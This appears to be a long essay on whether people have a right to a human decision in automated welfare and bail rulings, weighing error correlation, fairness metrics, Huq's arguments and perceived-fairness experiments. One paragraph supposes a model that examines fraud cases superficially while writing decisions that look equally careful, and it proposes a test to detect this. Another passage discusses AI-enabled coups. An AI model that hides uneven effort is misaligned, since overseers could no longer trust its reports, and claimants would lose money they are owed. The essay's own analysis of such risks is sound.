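An error rate does not show whether the errors fall on different people each time or on the same ones. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for three benefits and are entitled to all of them. Officials decide each application independently and wrongly refuse 8 per cent. A single program decides all the applications and wrongly refuses 3 per cent, but it refuses the same 3,000 people all three benefits because the same fault in their records causes each error.

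| Who decides | Wrong refusals | People refused all three benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 24,000 | About 51 |
| One program | 9,000 | 3,000 |

The program makes far fewer errors, but almost 60 times as many people end up with nothing. Real officials are less independent than this comparison assumes, since they share training and may see an earlier refusal in the file. The software's errors may also overlap only partly. Still, an agency that compares only the error rates, 8 per cent for officials and 3 per cent for the program, would miss the difference in how many people end up with nothing. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the system is very accurate overall.

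Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about algorithmic monoculture is exaggerated. They mostly discuss hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed. If every employer uses the same algorithm, that may change who gets the jobs, but not how many people are left without one. This argument does not apply to benefits, because the benefits office must pay everyone who qualifies, and wrongly refusing one person does not free a place for another.

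Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and correct when they come from a single algorithm. Correcting one program could help all 3,000 people at once, whereas the officials' 24,000 errors would have a different cause for each official. This helps only if the agency looks for the fault and then reopens the old cases, which the Australian government did not do during Robodebt.

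An agency may not avoid many repeated errors by asking several models and following the majority. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the models share. More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

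On other tasks, models with similar average accuracy disagree about individuals. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) tested combinations of 11 models, various prompts and various scoring methods on 189 interviews. Two randomly chosen combinations with an AUC of at least 0.70 gave different depression screening results for 40 per cent of the people, on average. If a benefits office replaced one model with another of equal accuracy, many claimants might receive different decisions.

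### From the test to the office

A system may be less accurate in an office than in a test because the office has a different mix of cases. In *InsClaimBench*, the model Kimi-K2.6 was right on 86.8 per cent of car insurance claims but only 69.9 per cent of medical ones. If an agency tested it on equal numbers of each, it would score about 78 per cent, but in an office where nine claims in ten were medical, it would be right about 72 per cent of the time.

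Real claimants also write differently from the people who write test questions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different answers about eligibility for government benefits depending on signs of the writer's background in the text. Both models are now old, but an agency would still need to test a newer one on letters from its own claimants.

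A model might also work less carefully on certain tasks without disclosing it. For example, it might examine ordinary claims thoroughly and fraud cases superficially, yet write decisions that look equally careful in both. A good overall score could hide the difference, and so could a test that used neutral descriptions of the cases.

An agency could test whether the way a case is presented affects a model's accuracy by taking files whose correct outcome it already knows and giving each to the model twice, once as an ordinary claim and once as a suspected fraud. If the model made more errors in one version than in the other, its test score would be a poor guide to its accuracy on real cases.

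Staff complaints can point to errors but cannot measure how common they are. Robles (2026) reports in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that, according to a member of Congress, some employees of the US veterans' department say its claims technology produces incorrect information. To learn how often this happens, an agency would have to draw a random sample of real decisions and have experienced officials investigate each case again without seeing the first result.

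The sample need not be large. If officials were wrong in 8 per cent of cases and software in 3 per cent, checking about 320 decisions by each would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. But if people with late employer returns made up 2 per cent of claimants, a sample of that size would include only six or seven of them. The agency could therefore show that its software was more accurate than its officials without noticing that the software refused nearly everyone in Irena's position.

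## The case for giving up the right to a human decision

Suppose an agency has tested its software properly and found that it makes fewer mistakes than officials do, including for people in Irena's position. If the constitution still requires a human to decide, officials will refuse benefits to people whom the software would rightly have paid, and in bail cases judges will jail people whom it would rightly have released. These people never chose to bear the extra mistakes, and most of the voters who wanted humans to decide will probably never claim unemployment benefit or stand before a bail judge.

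A court that jails 10,000 people a year would jail 4,190 fewer, with no increase in crime, if it matched the best simulated result of the New York bail study.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the law professor Aziz Huq, reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes because the community wanted people to choose where to dig. The people found far fewer defective pipes than the tool had. These decisions were about pipes rather than legal rights, but they still left some households with defective pipes that the crews had missed.

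### Huq's four grounds

Huq points out that people take part in every machine decision, because they choose its data and its goal. A right to a human decision must therefore be a right to have a person exercise judgment after the software has classified someone. He considers only decisions that states make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and looks for a justification for a general right.

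Huq finds that machines often make fewer mistakes than officials at tasks either could do, which weakens the accuracy argument for a right to a human decision. He adds that American law does not promise anyone a correct result. The law allows criminal convictions on proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", even though some innocent people will be convicted, and under the *Mathews* test courts judge a procedure by how it works in cases generally. Huq's claim about machines is well supported for calculations, but less so for establishing facts from an incomplete file.

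People may also want to take part in a decision even if it makes no difference to the result. Huq doubts that the law protects this wish, since defendants mostly take part through lawyers. He also does not accept that a human decision is always more dignified. A hurried official may humiliate or dislike a claimant, while software is impersonal. He cites Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. But Woebot's users had chosen it, and it had no power to deny them money. Huq suggests that the remaining objection to automated decisions may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". Nobody has a right to mercy, though some people hope an official will show it.

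A stronger argument is that people know things the software does not. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes the case seriously but gives several replies:

- Reviewers make mistakes too. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places.
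- People with bad cases will also appeal. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and an official cannot easily tell them from the Catherines.
- If the law lists the relevant facts in advance, new facts from the claimant will rarely matter.
- Repairing the system's data helps everyone, whereas an appeal corrects one result.

The sentencing example is weak. There is no agreed correct sentence, so more variation does not prove more error. The reply about fixed rules does not account for people like Irena, who accepts the 26-week rule and disputes only the number 22. Her payslips contain the proof, and better data will come too late to help her.

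Huq then considers the complaint that software judges people by what others like them have done. He answers that states rely on such evidence all the time, for example when they require seat belts. He has more sympathy for a narrower objection, which he illustrates with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees what looks like a blue screen. If the screen was not blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight, because only the friend's belief depended on the actual screen.

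A purely statistical finding of fraud resembles the owner's guess, since it would name the same person whether or not they had cheated. Punishing people on that basis gives them no reason to be honest. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern rather than the individual's, and that states mostly use machine learning to predict. But a claimant whose honesty cannot protect her from a fraud finding surely has a complaint of her own, and Michigan's MiDAS system made such findings about past conduct. The objection requires evidence about the individual but not a human official, since software can use such evidence too.

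Finally, a human decision may benefit people other than the claimant. It slows the state down, which may be desirable if the software controls armed drones. It may also stop officials from trusting software blindly, limit the power that governments gain from data, or let the law develop as new cases arise. Huq thinks an individual right is a poor tool for these purposes. Audits can deal with blind trust, for example, and claimants who appeal one at a time can do little about the state's power.

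So Huq finds no general right to a human decision. Each argument for one depends on facts that differ from one decision to the next, or describes a problem that another measure would solve better. He accepts only practical limits. Machines should not decide where there is too little data, where nobody can measure the outcome, or where the decision requires a moral judgment. On this view, an official would still decide whether Irena made "reasonable efforts" in March. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) doubts that the limit on moral judgments will last, because Huq wrote before language models could produce plausible moral reasoning.

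### A better decision instead

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality, so "well-calibrated" here covers more than statistical calibration. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq adds that designers should have to justify their choices in light of the best available technology.

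Huq's standard changes what people can complain about. Catherine Taylor could object that the system was flawed, but an error about her would not be enough on its own. If the register of insured work is correct for 99 people in 100, the office's software may well meet the standard, and Irena would then lose even though she worked 27 weeks.

Cary Coglianese, another American law professor, supports Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He wants people to have the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine, and predicts that they may one day demand machine decisions as a right. His evidence includes eBay's automated tool for settling disputes. Customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute, though that may only show that frequent customers have more disputes. But some claimants wait years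 for an official's decision. If officials also wrongly refused 8 claims in 100 and software 3, it would be reasonable to ask for the software. A constitutional right to a machine decision would still be unwise, since a bad update could make the software worse than the officials.

Cox objects that a right to a better decision is worth little when nobody is sure what "better" means. Suppose, using invented figures, that a designer thinks it 60 per cent likely that two job applications were too few for someone with a father in hospital, and 40 per cent likely that they were enough. Designers usually program the likelier view, so the software refuses payment. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the designer should prefer to pay, because 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1. Cox argues that picking the most plausible rule ignores what is at stake if it is wrong. Designers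 could program software to weigh such doubts, so this is an argument against careless design more than against machines.

### Equal reliability and equal errors

"Better" can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees on what the software should predict. Suppose a test flags defendants who are likely to miss court, so that the judge can jail them. The share of defendants who would miss court if released (the base rate) is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people the test flags would miss court (its precision), and it fails to flag 30 per cent of those who would (its miss rate). The table shows what happens to 2,000 defendants from each group.

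| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 1,000 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Overlooked | 300 | 120 |
| Would come to court | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The false positive rate is the share of people the test flags among those who would have come to court. Someone who would have come to court is four times as likely to go to jail in group A as in group B. A fifth of the test's flags are mistakes. The test flags more people in group A, so it makes more mistakes there, and those mistakes are spread over fewer people who would have come to court.

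No adjustment can remove the difference while precision and miss rates stay equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula:

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5 per cent. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 4.4 per cent. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the defendants rather than the test. All three measures can be the same for both groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the test is perfect.

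Differing base rates explain a dispute over COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both were right. In the data, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. But the data record arrests, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are themselves distorted.

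A court that enforced a right to a well-calibrated decision would have to choose between these measures. If it ordered equal false positive rates, the agency could comply by wrongly flagging 280 people in group B instead of 70. That would jail 210 more people who would have come to court, and only half the flags in group B would be correct. Or the agency could lower group A's false positive rate to 4.4 per cent at the same precision, but the test would then fail to flag 825 of the 1,000 defendants in group A who would miss court.

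Requiring equal precision can be just as awkward. If a better test cut the wrongful flags in group A from 175 to 44 and changed nothing else, precision there would rise to 94 per cent. The court would have to object to this improvement, even though it left nobody worse off, because group B's precision would still be 80 per cent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests matching the measure of fairness to the decision. Equal false positive rates suit detention, because a false positive locks up someone who would have done no harm, while equal miss rates may suit a test that only triggers a second look. An agency can equalise error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it then treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, which equality law may forbid. Huq (2019) would have courts look at the net burden a system places on a racial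 minority. That seems closer to what matters but is much harder to measure.

The conflict between fairness measures can be partly avoided. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates, because calibration is a weaker requirement than equal precision. These decisions are usually somewhat less accurate. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), a decision rule can satisfy both equal precision and equal error rates if people change their behaviour in response to it.

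Calibration alone would give people little protection. If a court scored everyone by their group's average risk, 50 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B, the scores would be perfectly calibrated. But if it jailed everyone who scored above 40 per cent, it would jail all of group A and nobody in group B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) compares such scoring to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Huq's wider standard should rule out such scoring, but judges would have to decide how much information about each person a system must use.

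### Who could prove that a system is badly calibrated

Irena has only one case, and *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that calibration can't show whether a single prediction was right. Suppose the benefits office gives a group of claims a 30 per cent chance of being faulty, but only 20 per cent are. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error, someone would need the results of about 150 investigated claims with that score, and only the office has them. For defendants in jail, nobody has the results, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

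Which groups the investigator checks also matters. *Calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) argues for checking much finer groups than those based on sex and race. One such group could be people whose employers file late, but finer groups have fewer cases to test.

Huq accepts that individual lawsuits are a poor way to enforce this right. In the Psyche essay he prefers compulsory audits or an ombudsman, and in *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* he combines regulation in advance with lawsuits on behalf of groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) describes the class action as the law's basic way of handling many similar claims. A class action worked for the Idaho plaintiffs who challenged their care budgets, but the federal court in the MiDAS case found the claimants' situations too different for one.

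An agency may also have a financial reason not to look for faults. Huq reports that the Michigan agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS. A court could respond by requiring the agency to prove that its software meets the standard. Otherwise the right would depend on auditors whom parliament can leave without money or staff, and that would be a poor replacement for a right that Irena can use herself.

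### Would an opt-out meet the argument?

The White House's non-binding 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". One objection to a right to a human decision is that it imposes extra mistakes on people who did not choose them. An opt-out seems to answer this objection, because only people who ask for a human decision get one.

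But the people with the most to gain from opting out of automated decisions may be those with bad cases. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) points out that someone whom an accurate system would rate as high risk may prefer an inaccurate one. Suppose officials decide 8 per cent of benefit claims wrongly and software 3 per cent, whether or not the claimant is entitled. Someone who isn't entitled then has an 8 per cent chance of getting the money if an official decides and a 3 per cent chance if the software does.

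The table compares an opt-out before the decision with a human review after a refusal (all figures are invented).

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide every claim | 720 | 80 |
| Software decides every claim | 270 | 30 |
| The 1,000 people who are not entitled opt out | 270 | 80 |
| Everyone whom the software refuses gets a human review | 22 | 108 |

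The opt-out helps none of the entitled claimants here and adds 50 wrongful payments. Review after a refusal does much better, because an entitled person loses only if both the software and the official make a mistake. It is also cheaper than having officials decide everything, since they look at 1,240 files instead of 10,000. The figure of 22 is optimistic, because it depends on officials not being misled by whatever misled the software. If officials overlooked half of the software's wrongful refusals, 135 would remain, but there would still be fewer total errors than with software alone.

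This is a reasonable answer to Huq where a mistake in the claimant's favour mainly costs money. It is less convincing for bail, because a defendant who opts out in the hope of a lenient judge may put other people at risk. An opt-out meets the objection about unchosen mistakes only if the person who opts out bears the consequences of those mistakes.

Wealthier people already have something like an opt-out from automated decisions. Levesque describes child welfare systems that flag poor families for possible mistreatment when they seek publicly funded mental health care. Families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never appear in the data. A legal opt-out could give poorer people a similar choice, but only if the agency tells them about it and an official can see them before their rent is due.

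## The case for a human decision when machines are more accurate

An opt-out lets Irena have an official decide her case. But if the software makes fewer mistakes than officials do, even with files like hers, opting out makes her more likely to lose money she is owed. Anyone who still defends human decisions then needs a reason that does not depend on error rates. The five main candidates are dignity, reciprocity, answerability, mercy and limits on state power. Some of these would require an official to decide every case. Others would require only that an official hear appeals, or that people control the rules the software applies.

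### Dignity

Article 1 of the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig explained this with the "object formula", which draws on Kant. Under this formula, the state violates a person's dignity if it degrades them to an object, a mere means or an interchangeable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the idea, and wrote in a 1969 case about a household survey that the state would be treating a person as a thing if it forcibly recorded and catalogued their whole personality.

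Applied to software, the argument is that a risk score uses only features Irena shares with other people, which makes her interchangeable with anyone who has the same data. Only another person can recognise her as an individual. A state that leaves the refusal to software therefore treats her as an object, even if the refusal is correct.

The Court itself gave the best reply in a 1970 judgment on wiretapping. It pointed out that people are often objects of the law simply because they have to obey it, so the formula can only indicate a direction. The state violates human dignity only if it calls a person's status as a subject into question. A form letter from a clerk who spent ten seconds on the file presumably does not do this. If the same letter came from a program, gave reasons and let Irena answer, it is hard to see why it would.

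In 1959 the Court had drawn a different conclusion from the same idea. It held that a person must not be merely the object of a court's decision, and must therefore be able to speak before the decision and influence the result. On this reading, dignity entitles Irena to a hearing. As with the right to be heard in Convention 108+, it is unclear whether having a language model read her letter would be enough. If it is not, an official must consider her view, but only if she disputes the result.

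Levesque sees a loss of dignity when software reduces some people to predictions while wealthier people get human attention. But Levesque also describes business travellers who signed up for automated border checks to save time, so dealing with a machine is evidently not degrading in itself. Having to deal with one is insulting when other people have a choice, and a right to see an official on request would remove that insult.

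### Reciprocity

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to "wear thin" as technology improves. They argue instead from democratic equality that people who judge others should be exposed to such judgments themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows they could one day be the defendant, so the verdict is a form of self-government. Software cannot go to prison, so it is not exposed to the judgments it makes, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once robots could also be defendants.

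The argument suits juries, its main example, better than a benefits office. A caseworker could lose their job and claim the same benefit as Irena, but a British asylum caseworker will almost certainly never need asylum in Britain. If the exchange of roles has to be realistic, many human decisions fail the test too. If a remote possibility is enough, that possibility may have little effect on how officials treat people.

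Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reciprocity is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, a judge who could be put on trial has a reason not to be cruel or careless. A program has no privileged position to protect, and an agency can test whether the program treats similar people alike. The reply is convincing if reciprocity is only a means, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that being judged by one's equals is part of democracy.

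Reciprocity, taken seriously, requires a human in every criminal trial, because in a criminal trial the community condemns one of its members. It requires much less for unemployment benefit, because reciprocity already exists among the people who control the rule. The voters who elect the parliament that sets the 26-week condition can lose their jobs too.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If an official refuses Irena, she can ask that official why, and the official may lose their job if the answer is bad enough, whereas a program has nothing to lose. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, so blaming them seems unfair and blaming the machine is pointless. If the state owes people someone who will justify a decision and take the blame for it, software cannot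 fill that role, however accurate it is.

People can be responsible for a system as well as for a single decision. An agency head who approves software knowing that it wrongly refuses 3 claims in 100 is responsible for those refusals, and someone who chose an unpredictable system can hardly use its unpredictability as an excuse. The Royal Commission into Robodebt, for example, criticised individuals for their part in the scheme. So it seems that someone can be held responsible without a human making each decision, provided that the law names the responsible person. Austria's new procedure, however, attributes a ruling only to "the authority".

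Requiring an official in every case may even make it harder to find the right person to blame. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems that appear to involve a person but decide without one. An official who signs 300 refusals a day creates this appearance and takes the blame, while the people who chose the software go unnoticed. Voters who don't know that decisions have been automated are also less likely to ask whether they want them to be.

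Answerability therefore requires a named person to be in charge of the rules and, when someone objects, an official to examine the case and sign the answer in their own name.

### Mercy and moral perception

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the idea that human judgment is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, and that algorithms are not ready to make such decisions and may never be. Algorithms also rely too much on what can be counted. An algorithm can easily count Irena's two job applications, but someone has to see why her weeks at the hospital matter.

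A language model can read her letter and discuss it sympathetically, so the point about counting is weaker than it was in 2023. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) goes further and argues that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. It connects mercy with reciprocity, because judges who can imagine themselves in the dock are more inclined to show it. A program that spares everyone with a sick parent is lenient, but it is applying a rule, and on this view mercy comes from someone who could justly have been harsher and chose not to be.

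Software may also change what people want from the law. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice". They predict that AI will encourage a turn towards codified justice by offering efficiency and at least the appearance of impartiality. If they are right, a claim that software is "more accurate" may partly reflect a change in the legal standard. For example, an employment office could reach almost perfect accuracy by replacing "reasonable efforts" with "eight applications a month".

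The opposing case is also strong. Officials' mercy is uneven, as the asylum judges in Miami showed, and Huq denies that anyone has a right to it. Officials also often have no lawful way to show mercy. If Irena had really worked only 25 weeks and the statute had no hardship clause, an official who paid her would be breaking the law.

Where parliament has left room for mercy, only people who would otherwise lose need it. Software could therefore approve claims, and an official could hear anyone it refused. Solove and Matsumi warn that people often review a machine's output badly, so the official should start by listening to Irena rather than by checking the software's draft. In sentencing, every convicted defendant has a reason to ask for mercy, so a human should decide every case.

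### Officials who can refuse

Governments need many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes a judge's conscience as the ability to see that a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way to avoid it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue more broadly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI could end that dependence.

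Suppose a minister secretly orders the benefits agency to deny benefits to everyone who took part in a strike. The agency has 200 officials, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing the order or telling a journalist (the figures are invented). If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If software decides every claim and only five engineers can change it, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. More accurate software would do more harm, because it would miss fewer of the strikers.

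Real officials are less independent than this argument assumes. People who see their colleagues obey tend to obey too, and Robodebt continued for years despite all the people working in the department. Officials who can resist an unjust order can also quietly ignore a just law, such as one that entitles foreigners to benefits. A change to software can also leave a record for a court to read, which a minister's phone call may not.

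The law can preserve most of the protection without involving an official in every case. It can require several people who do not answer to the same minister to approve each change to the software, and let an outside body run test claims through it. Independent people should also hear appeals, and their rulings should bind the agency in similar cases, unlike the Australian tribunal's rulings on Robodebt. When the state uses force, as in an arrest or a deportation, an appeal may come too late, so the case for requiring a person to agree each time is much stronger.

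### Do people find machine decisions unfair?

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how Americans react to machine judges. In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read a story about John Smith, who either lost a dispute over a $2,500 camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

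| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| An outsider can follow the decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the first experiment, the gap between human and algorithm did not clearly differ between the three stories, although a prison sentence calls for moral judgment and a smudge on a lens does not. Neither experiment clearly showed that a hearing before an algorithm was worth less than one before a human. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and made an understandable decision scored about as well as a human who did neither.

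Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one, so it is relevant to a benefits office whose officials now send out refusals without a hearing or a clear explanation. A human who provided both still scored higher than an algorithm that did.

Participants' beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, and their beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and whether he had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. These shares depend on assumptions that nobody can check with the data. If they are roughly right, more than half of the objection concerns the quality of the decision and might fade if people came to believe that machines decide better. About 30 per cent remains unexplained and could reflect reciprocity or mercy,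 but also unfamiliarity.

A German experiment came closer to Irena's situation. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people official decisions about a daycare place, a university application and a refugee's request to move closer to his sister. Some letters gave no reasons, some referred only to "the applicable regulations", some stated the general rule, and some applied it to the individual. When the letter applied the rule to the individual, the fairness gap between human and automated decisions was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with more than 0.47 in the other groups. The gap was no longer statistically significant for the refugee and the student, but it remained significant for the daycare place.

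Giving reasons made more difference than whether a human or a machine decided. By the study's estimates, an automated decision that explained what caused the result scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision without reasons.

More recent work has tested combinations of the two. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 people. Overall, the gap disappeared when a human considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated such combined decisions about as fair as human ones.

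### What perceived fairness can prove

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair, so a government has a practical reason to care about these ratings. Based on the experiments, an agency that cannot afford an official for every claim could start by giving claimants individual reasons for its decisions.

The ratings are weaker evidence of how claimants would react, because participants read about strangers and had nothing at stake. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

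A procedure can also seem fair without being fair. In the German study, an empty reference to "the applicable regulations" raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions. In the 2026 American study, a reviewer who did almost nothing was enough to close the gap. The study warns that agencies could use such reviewers to make a bad system look legitimate, which it calls "human-washing".

The ratings are also a poor foundation for a constitutional right. If Irena's right to an official depended on most people finding machines unfair, she would lose it once they got used to them. Parliament may still employ officials because voters prefer them, but that is a reason for an ordinary statute. A constitutional right binds future majorities, so it has to rest on an argument that does not depend on what the majority feels, such as dignity or the limits of power.

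### Governing society or completing a task

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, and argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. This extends Huq's argument about unnecessary mistakes far beyond welfare and bail.

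Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February 2026 that people would want AI to make the decisions where lives or safety are at stake. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

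Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that centralised authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He said the Axios report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and having it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

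All three men therefore reject, at least in public, the idea that better results alone give AI the right to govern. They could still disagree about nearly every specific use of AI, because much depends on what counts as a task.

A benefit ruling is an exercise of public power over Irena, even when the software correctly compares her weeks with the 26-week threshold that parliament chose and can change. Unlike a passenger, who chooses where the car goes, Irena has to accept the ruling unless she can overturn it. She should therefore be able to take it to a person.

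Deciding what counts as "reasonable efforts" is closer to governing. Parliament left the meaning open for someone to settle case by case. If a single model settles it 200,000 times a year, its answers determine what the country expects of an unemployed person with a father in hospital, and nobody voted for that standard. The authority could publish criteria in advance and let the model apply them, which would turn the decision back into a task. But no list of criteria will cover every situation, and officials should decide the cases it misses.

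Officials also need to decide enough cases to stay good at it. Bhorat argues in *The Right To Be Free From Automation* that people who hand over moral and political decisions get less practice in making them. An official who hears one appeal a month, and has never decided a claim without software, may not know how to handle the appeal. The office should therefore let officials decide some claims themselves from the start, even if the software would make slightly fewer mistakes.
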